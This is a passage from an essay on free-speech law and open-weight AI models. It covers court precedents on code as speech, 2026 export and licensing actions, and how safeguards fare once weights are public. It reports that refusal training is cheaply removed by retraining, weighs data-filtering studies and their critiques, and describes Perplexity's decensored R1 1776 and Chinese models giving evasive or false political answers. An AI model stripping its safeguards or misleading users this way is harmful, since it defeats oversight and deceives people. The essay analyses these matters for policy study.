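The effect on beliefs is even harder to predict. A refusal is visible, and it may annoy people into looking elsewhere or convince them that the company is hiding something. Someone who asks for the case against immigration and gets three vague lines may conclude that there isn't much of a case. If so, the vague answer changes opinions more than the refusal does, although only the refusal looks like censorship. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to get full answers, vague answers or refusals, and compare their beliefs before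 and after.

The results also date quickly. The Oversight Board tested Claude Opus 4.1 in March 2026 and published its study in July, but Anthropic had published scores for Opus 4.7 in April. Google's acceptance rate in the think tank's tests rose from 46 per cent in February 2024 to 91 per cent in autumn 2025. A ranking of models is therefore a poor guide to what they will refuse a year later. Anyone can repeat Anthropic's and the Board's tests on newer models, because Anthropic has released its prompts and its instructions for the judge, and the Board has published the wording of all seven requests.

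## Whether publishing model weights is itself speech

Several of the models in those tests, including Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, are open-weight, so users can change what the models refuse. A government worried about such a model may want to stop its developer from publishing the weights, or require a licence first. The Abundance Institute, a think tank, told US officials in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment limits their power to do either. CDT (2024), a civil liberties group, warned them that they might have to tailor any rules on open models to satisfy the amendment.

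The claim is that a developer who posts a model's weights, a file of billions of numbers, is publishing something, as a scientist does when she posts a paper. The supposed speech is the release itself, not the model's later output. If that is right, a ban on release or a licensing requirement is a prior restraint, meaning that the government restricts speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards.

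US courts have presumed prior restraints unconstitutional since *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). One reason is that the public can't judge whether a censor was right to block something they haven't seen. A licensing scheme can be constitutional if it has the three safeguards the Supreme Court set out in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case: the official must decide within a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review the decision quickly, and the government must go to court to stop the publication and prove its case there.

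### From encryption to gun files

The main precedents come from disputes over encryption. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a paper, in source code and in plain English instructions. The State Department told him Snuffle was a munition and he needed a licence to export any of the three. Posting the code on the internet counted as exporting it. The department later dropped its objection to the paper.

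Judge Fletcher (1999) held for a divided appeals court in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. People write and read programs as source code, which other software must translate into object code before a computer can run it. Fletcher found that cryptographers use source code much as economists use graphs, to state an idea precisely and let colleagues test it. The government argued that code, unlike a recipe, can control a machine. She answered that if any functional element removed protection, officials could censor speech as soon as computers obeyed spoken commands. The rules also failed the *Freedman* test, because an application that officials referred to the president could wait indefinitely and no court could review a refusal.

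Judge Nelson, dissenting, called encryption code a building tool. Academics might discuss it, he wrote, but most people who obtain it just want to keep their messages secret. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, which then became moot, so other judges may find *Bernstein* persuasive but don't have to follow it.

*Junger v. Daley* began when a professor wanted to post encryption code that showed how computers work. The appeals court held that source code is protected speech, subject to intermediate scrutiny, and compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The court did not decide whether the export rules on encryption code were valid.

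*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is more useful for weights because the defendant had posted object code as well as source code. The program decrypted DVDs, which a federal copyright law prohibited. The court reasoned that instructions to a computer are never speech, while what a program conveys to an ordinary user may or may not be. It considered code that one programmer shows another to be presumably speech, even in object form, if the other programmer can learn something from it. But the court upheld the ban under intermediate scrutiny because it targeted the program's ability to unlock discs, not what a reader could learn from the code.

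In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) reviewed all three cases before deciding one about files for 3D-printing guns. New Jersey had made it a crime to give such files to people in the state who weren't registered or licensed as gun manufacturers. She held that the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code, and that anyone claiming its protection must show an expressive use. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint listed many kinds of files without explaining what was expressive about them.

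The Third Circuit refused in April to rehear the case, according to *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (Knapp, 2026). In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment automatically covers communicative code or does so only when there are further signs of expression. The answer could matter a great deal for weights, because a developer could much more easily show that weights convey information than that people use them to express ideas.

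### Numbers that nobody wrote

Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights work mainly as instructions for a machine, whereas people use source code to express ideas to each other. Mark and Scher (2025) make a similar distinction in *Governing AI R&D*. They expect courts to protect the algorithms that train and run a model, because engineers write, read and teach them. They don't expect the same protection for the weights, because people don't discuss a trillion parameters individually.

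Mark and Scher support this by saying that the *Bernstein* court denied protection to object code, but Fletcher took no position on object code because nobody had given her evidence about its expressive uses. The comparison between object code and weights is also imperfect. Object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, while weights come out of a training process and have no human-readable original. That makes it harder to call weights anyone's composition. It also means that a researcher who wants to share exactly what training produced can't share a readable version instead.

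The better argument against protection is that most people who download a model want to run it, just as most people who downloaded encryption code wanted to encrypt something. In *Corley*'s terms, they are passing instructions to a computer. A person who loads a weights file and starts chatting may learn a lot from the model's answers but learns nothing from the file itself. On this view, the file is more like an engine than a text, and a government can regulate it as it regulates engines.

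The best case for protection involves a university researcher who publishes weights so that others can test her findings. Suppose she claims that a small change to a model's weights makes it stop refusing requests. Her paper can describe the change, but other researchers need the altered weights to check her claim, see what else changed and look for a defence. Access to a hosted model wouldn't be enough, because they couldn't inspect its internals and the company might retire it before they finished. She is publishing the weights for the reasons that persuaded Fletcher, precision and peer review, and her audience can learn from them with the right software. Fletcher also held that a restraint is no less serious when the author could have expressed the idea in another form.

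A second argument would protect weights even if they aren't speech. SpeechMap points out in *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* that the old licensing laws controlled printing presses but left people free to talk in the town square. If people increasingly write with models, a licence for models resembles a licence for presses. The Supreme Court's ruling against Minnesota's tax on paper and ink gives this argument some support. But that tax targeted newspapers, and it made printing more expensive without preventing any disaster. A rule limited to models that could help someone start an epidemic would leave writers many other models to use.

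Each side's best example represents only some releases. A teacher who posts a tiny network that recognises handwritten digits, so that her students can take it apart, has a strong speech claim even under Krause's test. A company that posts a powerful model mainly to win customers has a weaker one, although researchers will study that model too. Courts would therefore do better to look at what a particular law restricts than to rule on weights in general. For example, a ban on publishing any weights would stop the teacher, but a rule limited to models above some tested level of danger would not.

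### A licence to release a model

Mark and Scher think a government could require approval before a company releases a dangerous model, even if courts found that the First Amendment applied, as long as the scheme had safeguards like those in *Freedman*. That is plausible, but a serious test for dangerous abilities may take months, and *Freedman* requires a quick decision. The government would also have to justify each refusal in court, possibly by revealing what the model can do.

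The government could avoid some of the *Freedman* safeguards if the licence didn't depend on content, because the Supreme Court doesn't require all of them for content-neutral permits, such as those for events in a park. It is unclear whether a model licence would count as content-neutral. As Salib stresses in his argument about outputs, a regulator has to judge a model by what it writes. But a regulator who tests whether a model can design a pathogen is measuring an ability, regardless of the opinions the model expresses.

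In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under the same export regulations that Bernstein had fought. A June 12 letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In a statement quoted in Daring Fireball's *U.S. Government Directs Anthropic to Shut Down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had to disable both models for all customers. The department withdrew the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

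If the First Amendment applied, the order would be hard to defend under *Freedman*, because it took effect at once and left Anthropic to seek permission. EFF, the digital rights group that backed the challenge to encryption controls in the 1990s, argues that restricting access to models raises the same constitutional concerns. But Anthropic had never published these weights, and most of the people the order cut off were using a hosted chatbot. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the export rules covered those users, since someone who sends a prompt receives an answer, not the model's weights or code. The order is therefore better evidence of the government's willingness to license models than of a right to publish them.

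The same essay notes an exception in the export rules for software already widely disseminated. A developer who had posted weights for anyone to download could probably make better use of that exception than Anthropic.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Even if publishing weights is speech, a court might allow a prior restraint if the danger is great enough. The closest precedent is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and had relied on public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons design as restricted even if a private citizen works it out.

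Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. He accepted that the article was no do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would delay its publication, while wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war. No appeals court ruled on his decision. That September, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, the government dropped the case and the magazine published the article.

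Warren's decision is the view of one trial judge, but it shows that a court may restrain even readable text about a public question. So developers can't assume they could release a model even if courts agreed that weights are speech. Mark and Scher say that the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to justify such a restraint. Releasing weights easily meets the last condition, because nobody can recall every copy. Immediacy is harder to show, since somebody would still have to use the model, obtain materials and succeed. But a country would also have needed years to build the bomb Morland described, and Warren didn't treat that as decisive.

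Warren could read the article and hear physicists argue about particular paragraphs. A judge in a weights case could not do the same, because no paragraph in a weights file contains the recipe for a pathogen. The government would have to rely on tests of what people can do with the model's help, and the developer could answer with tests of its own.

### Request, restriction or order

In December 2026, a dispute over cryptography came closer to the facts of *Progressive*. Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, had asked both companies to halt this research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).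 VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, and said it was unclear whether every company agreed. The NSA disputed the reports on December 8, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

Anthropic's *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says the companies reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. The statement does not mention a pause or an order.

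The First Amendment treats these possibilities very differently. An order not to publish would be a prior restraint. The companies would have a much stronger claim than someone who wants to release weights, because a description of a mathematical weakness is ordinary scientific writing. The government would also have to explain why the order was urgent even though the companies say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public. An order that lasted only until banks and websites had changed their encryption would be easier to defend than a permanent one.

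A request leaves the company free to refuse, so it is lawful unless officials back it with a threat. A company that withholds its own findings restrains nobody else, and it may have good reasons for withholding them. Security researchers, for example, routinely delay publication so that others can fix a flaw.

| What happened in 2026 | What kind of limit it was |
|---|---|
| In June, the Commerce Department required a licence for two Anthropic models | An order |
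| In June, as SpeechMap recounts, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved | A request that the company accepted but criticised |
| In December, news reports said the NSA had asked for a pause in cryptography research | A request, if the reports are right |
| In December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they were withholding their methods | A voluntary restriction, made in consultation with the government |

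The categories are harder to separate when the same government uses all of them. SpeechMap argues that after the June shutdown Anthropic can't in practice loosen the cybersecurity filters that officials reviewed, even though no rule forbids it. By the same reasoning, a company might treat a later request from the NSA as an order. That worry is fair, but the joint statement is weak evidence of coercion. In it, the companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which they would probably not have published if they were afraid to disagree with officials. Outsiders can't check whether the companies were pressured, though, because the discussions were private.

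### Protecting one without the other

A court could protect a model's outputs and still let a government ban the release of its weights. If Congress let a company offer a powerful chatbot but forbade it to publish the weights, a tenant could still ask the chatbot about eviction, and a columnist could still get help with a column attacking the governor. Their right to receive answers doesn't include a right to the weights, just as Lamont's right to receive the *Peking Review* didn't include a right to its printing plates. The developer's claim to be an editor is also a weak argument against the ban. Barthold bases that claim on the developer's control over training and guardrails, and a developer who publishes weights lets everyone else undo those choices.

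The two rights would still overlap for some people. If every hosted model refused to write the satirist's joke about a religion, a ban on open weights would take away the only model that might write it. A court concerned with readers and users would have to ask what else was available to them.

Publishing a model's weights could also be speech even if the model's outputs are not. Atkinson and colleagues argue that a model's outputs aren't speech because the model intends nothing by them. But a researcher who publishes altered weights to show her colleagues that a safeguard fails does intend a message, and they will understand it. Similarly, a geologist who publishes a seismograph trace is speaking, even though an earthquake produced the trace. A court could accept everything Atkinson and colleagues say about chatbots, let a state regulate the model's answers as it likes, and still hold that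 the state can't require the researcher to get a licence before she publishes the weights.

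## Which limits remain once model weights are public

A state with the power to regulate a model's answers can fine the company that hosts the model. Once the company publishes the weights, thousands of people can run their own copies, and most of the limits that companies and legislatures rely on become much less effective.

### What a download leaves behind

When a company releases a model's weights, its filters on prompts and answers stay on its own servers. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), researchers sent 200 prompts critical of China to Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, through Moonshot's own service. The service blocked 55 of them, separately from any the model refused. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar block at DeepSeek, whose service sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer.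 These filters don't apply to someone who runs either company's model on another machine, and that person has no account for the company to close.

Public weights include a model's trained refusals, but other people can remove them with further training. In a joint report, the chairmen of two US House committees put the cost of doing this to one powerful Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Only one person has to do the work, because they can post the altered copy for everyone else. Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training could consistently undo the existing methods within a few hundred steps.

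People can also weaken a safeguard by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues trained protected models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, one of the best methods for suppressing dangerous knowledge quickly stopped working. A firm that adapts a model to its own customer emails might do the same damage without knowing it.

A licence can forbid harmful uses or require payment, but someone has to enforce it. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reported that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under a restrictive licence, and the House chairmen write that some new Chinese licences make large commercial users negotiate separate agreements. Such terms work fairly well against a company with lawyers and a reputation, but do little against a blackmailer, who is already breaking more serious laws. The developer may not find out who is breaking the terms, since people can adapt a model, rename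 it and build it into other products.

### Leaving knowledge out

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model can produce less of it once its refusals are gone. To test how well this works, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. They trained one on the full dataset and the others on versions without biology documents that might help someone make a biological weapon.

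The filtering began with a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". In the strictest version, the team removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8 per cent of the main dataset. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the last stage of training and restored nearly half of them. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

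The team then tested the models with public questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. On the harder format, which required models to judge each possible answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as chance. They performed normally on unrelated subjects. The filtered models also withstood attempts to teach them the missing biology for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

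That is a big improvement on a very weak standard. The retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can retrain a model for 100 steps can probably run a few thousand more. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good text to train on. Creating the test questions and the matching collection of papers cost over $200,000, and material on real weapons should be harder to assemble.

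Keeping a model ignorant also helps less when the user can supply the relevant document. The filtered models did well on questions about a biology paper when its abstract was in the prompt. Another safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination of safeguards the team tried withstood retraining and supplied text used together.

Filtering training data seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues also found that models other researchers had trained on data without toxic text were not consistently harder to retrain to produce it than unfiltered models. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as abusiveness. If they are right, filtering can't stop an open-weight model from writing a satirist's joke about a religion, a seductive villain or a thousand hateful posts. This is partly good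 news for free speech, because the most durable limit works best on dangerous technical information, where the case for a limit is strongest, and poorly on opinions.

Filtering the training data still hurts legitimate users. A filter that discards documents because of two keywords will remove a lot of ordinary medical text, and a virologist who downloads the model can't ask anyone for an exemption. A company that hosts its model has more options. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests offering the public a filtered version and giving trusted users the full one.

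Later experiments disagree about how far the results can be trusted. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), researchers left viral proteins out of the training data for models that work with protein sequences. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses, and restoring the ability took more resources in larger models. This is encouraging because people worry most about larger models. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi went further and suppressed medical knowledge while training a one-billion-parameter model. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much text to restore the knowledge as with filtering alone.

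But *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) challenges the main finding of *Deep Ignorance*. Its experiments gave an unfiltered model much the same apparent resistance through an easy change to how the model's weights are expressed. Passing the test therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, and filtering may add little or no resistance of its own. The filtered models still had less of this knowledge when training ended, but a regulator shouldn't treat slow relearning in one experiment as proof that a release is safe.

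### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched a much more powerful model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 and promised to publish its weights by November 4. Before publishing them, it removed training material related to cyberattacks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of the company's test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
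|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The score rose by about 48 points with the cuts and would have risen by about 57 without them, so Moonshot gave up roughly a sixth of the improvement. The released model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

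The cuts probably achieved so little for two reasons. First, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with more training, so it inherited whatever K3 had already learned, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch. Second, hacking overlaps with ordinary programming. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed security material from two later stages of training but kept the general coding tasks. Filtering should work best on knowledge that appears in few documents and has few other uses, and hacking skill is close to the opposite.

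Moonshot's figures also compare what two versions can do, not how easily someone could train the missing 9.5 points back in.

Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). Maier adds that the company considered K3.1 Pro less capable than closed models that had been public for at least three months. Comparing a release with existing models is a sensible way to judge how much danger it adds, but hackers may not have the same access to two equally capable models. American companies put safeguards around the public versions of their closed models and can close a hacker's account. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations when government agencies tested it, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes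 simulated network attack*.

Moonshot accepted a weaker model to reduce misuse, but an attacker could instead download DeepSeek's model, which did better on the same test. One developer's restraint protects people only if other developers of equally good open models also show restraint.

### Political limits inside the weights

China's rules on political content apply to services for the public in mainland China, but people elsewhere can encounter the same restrictions when they download a Chinese model. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the Chinese model BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the questions and DeepSeek about 36 per cent, while no model from outside China refused more than 3 per cent. Some answers were worse than refusals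 because they were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist.

The gap shrank on less sensitive questions, as expected if regulation caused it, but Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that it did. Their refusal rates also don't show whether a limit is in the weights or on a company's servers. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's political restrictions were in the weights, since they persisted when people ran the model on their own machines. They collected about 10,000 questions that R1 censored but three other models did not flag as unsafe. R1 openly refused fewer than 3 per cent of these. It gave the rest a stock answer favourable to China, without the reasoning it normally writes out first.

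In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the country named in a request. They wrote requests in English for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government.

| Models | Refused, set in China | Refused, set in a foreign democracy | Refused, set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
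| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi gave instructions for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it described official channels instead. The Chinese models also refused more than half of the requests to mobilise people in support of a government, so the limit covers organising as well as criticism. The US models were also more cautious about China, much as the Oversight Board found with protest flyers.

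A company that checks a model only in English could easily miss such limits. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models evaded 23 per cent of political requests in Chinese without openly refusing, compared with 2 per cent in English.

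### R1 1776

Because DeepSeek had published R1's weights, Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, could try to remove the model's censorship. It released an altered version in early 2025 and named it R1 1776, after the year of American independence. eWeek quotes Perplexity as saying that it couldn't use R1's reasoning without first dealing with the model's bias and censorship.

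Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes a test with more than 1,000 examples in several languages, in which human reviewers and AI judges looked for evasive or sanitised answers. The company reports that further training removed the model's censorship and left its mathematics and reasoning intact.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that compressing Perplexity's model, a routine step that makes a model cheaper to run, could significantly alter what it censored. A person who downloads a compressed copy may therefore get different political limits from the ones Perplexity tested, even if nobody intended the difference. Safety limits could presumably shift in the same way.

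Perplexity also decided which topics needed correcting and which answers were factual, so its users relied on an American company's judgment instead of a Chinese company's. But they could compare the two models, and anyone who disliked both could make another, which users of a hosted chatbot cannot do.

### Undoing censorship and undoing safety

Further training that removes a model's refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square can also remove its refusal to explain a nerve agent. A developer can't publish weights that allow only the first change, because whoever runs the model decides what to train it on.

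Filtering training data is different, at least if the early results hold up. A censor could also use it by ordering developers to leave the 1989 massacre out of their data. The model would then have nothing to refuse, and its users might never suspect that something was missing. Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have already kept protests and similar events largely out of Chinese-language data. However, a reader outside China can fill such a gap by giving the model a history book, while someone who wants to make a pathogen would need documents that are much harder to find. Filtering works better for safety than for censorship because it lasts longest when the missing knowledge is scarce elsewhere.

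Supporters of open release value it as a check on any single censor, and they see R1 1776 as an example. A Saudi dissident with her own copy of a model can have it write her protest flyer without a company refusing her or recording her request. People who never download a model may benefit too, because a hosted service that refuses too much can lose customers to companies that run open models. Moonshot also argues that open release helps security because more organisations can inspect and repair their own software, including old programs that seldom get attention.

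Opponents object that nobody can reverse a release. If OpenAI learns that ChatGPT is helping people make pathogens, it can add a filter the same day, but Moonshot can't add one to copies of its model on other people's computers. The House chairmen argue that this danger has already arrived in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They also describe breaches at several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The breaches show that criminals use open models, but they don't show what this attacker could have done without one.

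The fact that public weights can't be recalled is a strong objection to releasing them only when a mistake would do great harm. Releasing a model that will write erotica or insult a religion does little lasting harm. But if a model could guide an ordinary person through making a pathogen, one bad release could endanger people for decades. I therefore think it is hard to defend a single policy for all open weights, whether permissive or restrictive.

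Staged release is a compromise in which the developer hosts a model first and publishes the weights later, if nothing has gone wrong. Moonshot allowed itself up to 12 days after launching K3.1 Pro to publish its weights, which is very little time to discover misuse. A longer delay helps if defenders can use the time. Software makers can fix the flaws that a new model finds, so a few months might prevent many attacks. Delay helps less against a pathogen, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer than a company will wait.

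A developer could instead publish the weights only if outside experts fail to get dangerous help from the model, even after retraining it. The tests should include retraining because the public will be able to retrain the model too. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists evaluation under realistic tampering among the problems researchers haven't solved. Giving the weights only to vetted researchers would be safer, though a single leak would make them public, and somebody would again have to decide who deserves access.

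Governments may impose conditions of their own. In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that help find software flaws. Depending on their final wording, the rules could affect what Chinese developers may publish for the rest of the world.

### Chinese models in American products

House chairmen Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar published their report on November 20, 2026, after a seven-month investigation into why American companies use Chinese open-weight models, whose weights are already public. They concluded that the models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones.

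According to company details in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one could take six months. Both companies said they had no contract with any Chinese developer and had paid none.

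So the usual ways of controlling a supplier don't work here. American officials have no contract they can threaten to end, and Chinese officials can't switch off a copy running in Virginia. The committees acknowledge that running the models in the United States also greatly reduces the risk that users' data will reach China. The remaining concern is how the models behave. The chairmen worry that American businesses are importing the priorities and assumptions of developers who "answer to Beijing".

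The studies of Chinese models give some reason to worry about political limits, but these should matter less in a chatbot that arranges refunds than in one that teaches history. Customising a model for refunds won't remove the limits, since nobody doing that work has a reason to look for them. They could then reach a school through a later product built on the same model.

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairmen's warning that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American open models that can compete. Chinese experts quoted in the state newspaper Global Times had called the inquiry an attempt to slow the adoption of Chinese AI (*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash*, 2026).

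A rule barring federal contractors from using Chinese models is fairly easy to defend, because the government is choosing what to buy. If Congress banned everyone in the United States from running a Chinese model, the closest precedent might be *Lamont*, the *Peking Review* case. The government would have a better case if it based the ban on a security flaw rather than the model's opinions. Building a good American alternative avoids the legal problem and gives users another model to compare with the Chinese ones.

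### Where the limits could move

Even when a model's weights are public, some people still depend on intermediaries to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Most people who want to use the model must therefore rent machines or go to a hosting company, which can install filters, respond to complaints and close accounts. A law could hold such a host to the same duties as a developer that runs its own model.

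This would restore some control over the largest models, which are likely to be the most dangerous. But it would bring back the problem open weights were supposed to solve. If a few hosts adopt the same rules, the satirist is no better off than before. And hosts can't restrict a small image generator that runs on a gaming computer, which is all a man needs to make fake nudes of a colleague.

Distributors can also limit access to models. Many developers post weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. It could remove a model designed for abuse, or ask people to identify themselves before they download a dangerous one. Researchers already have to register to get the biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used in their tests. But removing one model's page may achieve little. The page for R1 1776 listed 57,030 downloads in a month, along with 11 further-trained models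 and 12 compressed ones that other people had made from it. To withdraw the model, Hugging Face would have to find all these versions, and anyone with a copy could still post it on another site. A distributor can still make a model harder for casual users to find, which helps when they cause most of the harm, as with nudification.

App stores can also enforce limits after a model's weights are public. Few people who want to make a fake nude from a classmate's photo know how to run a model, so they look for an app that does it for them. Apple and Google can remove such an app from their stores, and Minnesota's nudification law applies to it, whichever model it uses. But neither the stores nor the law does much about someone who runs the software privately.

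Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the remaining limit is the law against what he does with the model. A state can punish people for making or sharing a sexual fake of a real person, breaking into a bank's network or threatening a stranger, without knowing which model helped. Such laws don't restrict a novelist who uses the same model, because she has harmed nobody. They are the least restrictive option and the only one that applies however the offender obtained the model, though the police still have to find him.

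Punishment is an even poorer response to an epidemic. For this risk, the best remaining place for a limit is between getting the instructions and making the pathogen. A company that sells synthetic DNA can check the sequence and the customer before filling an order, even if the customer's model answers every question.
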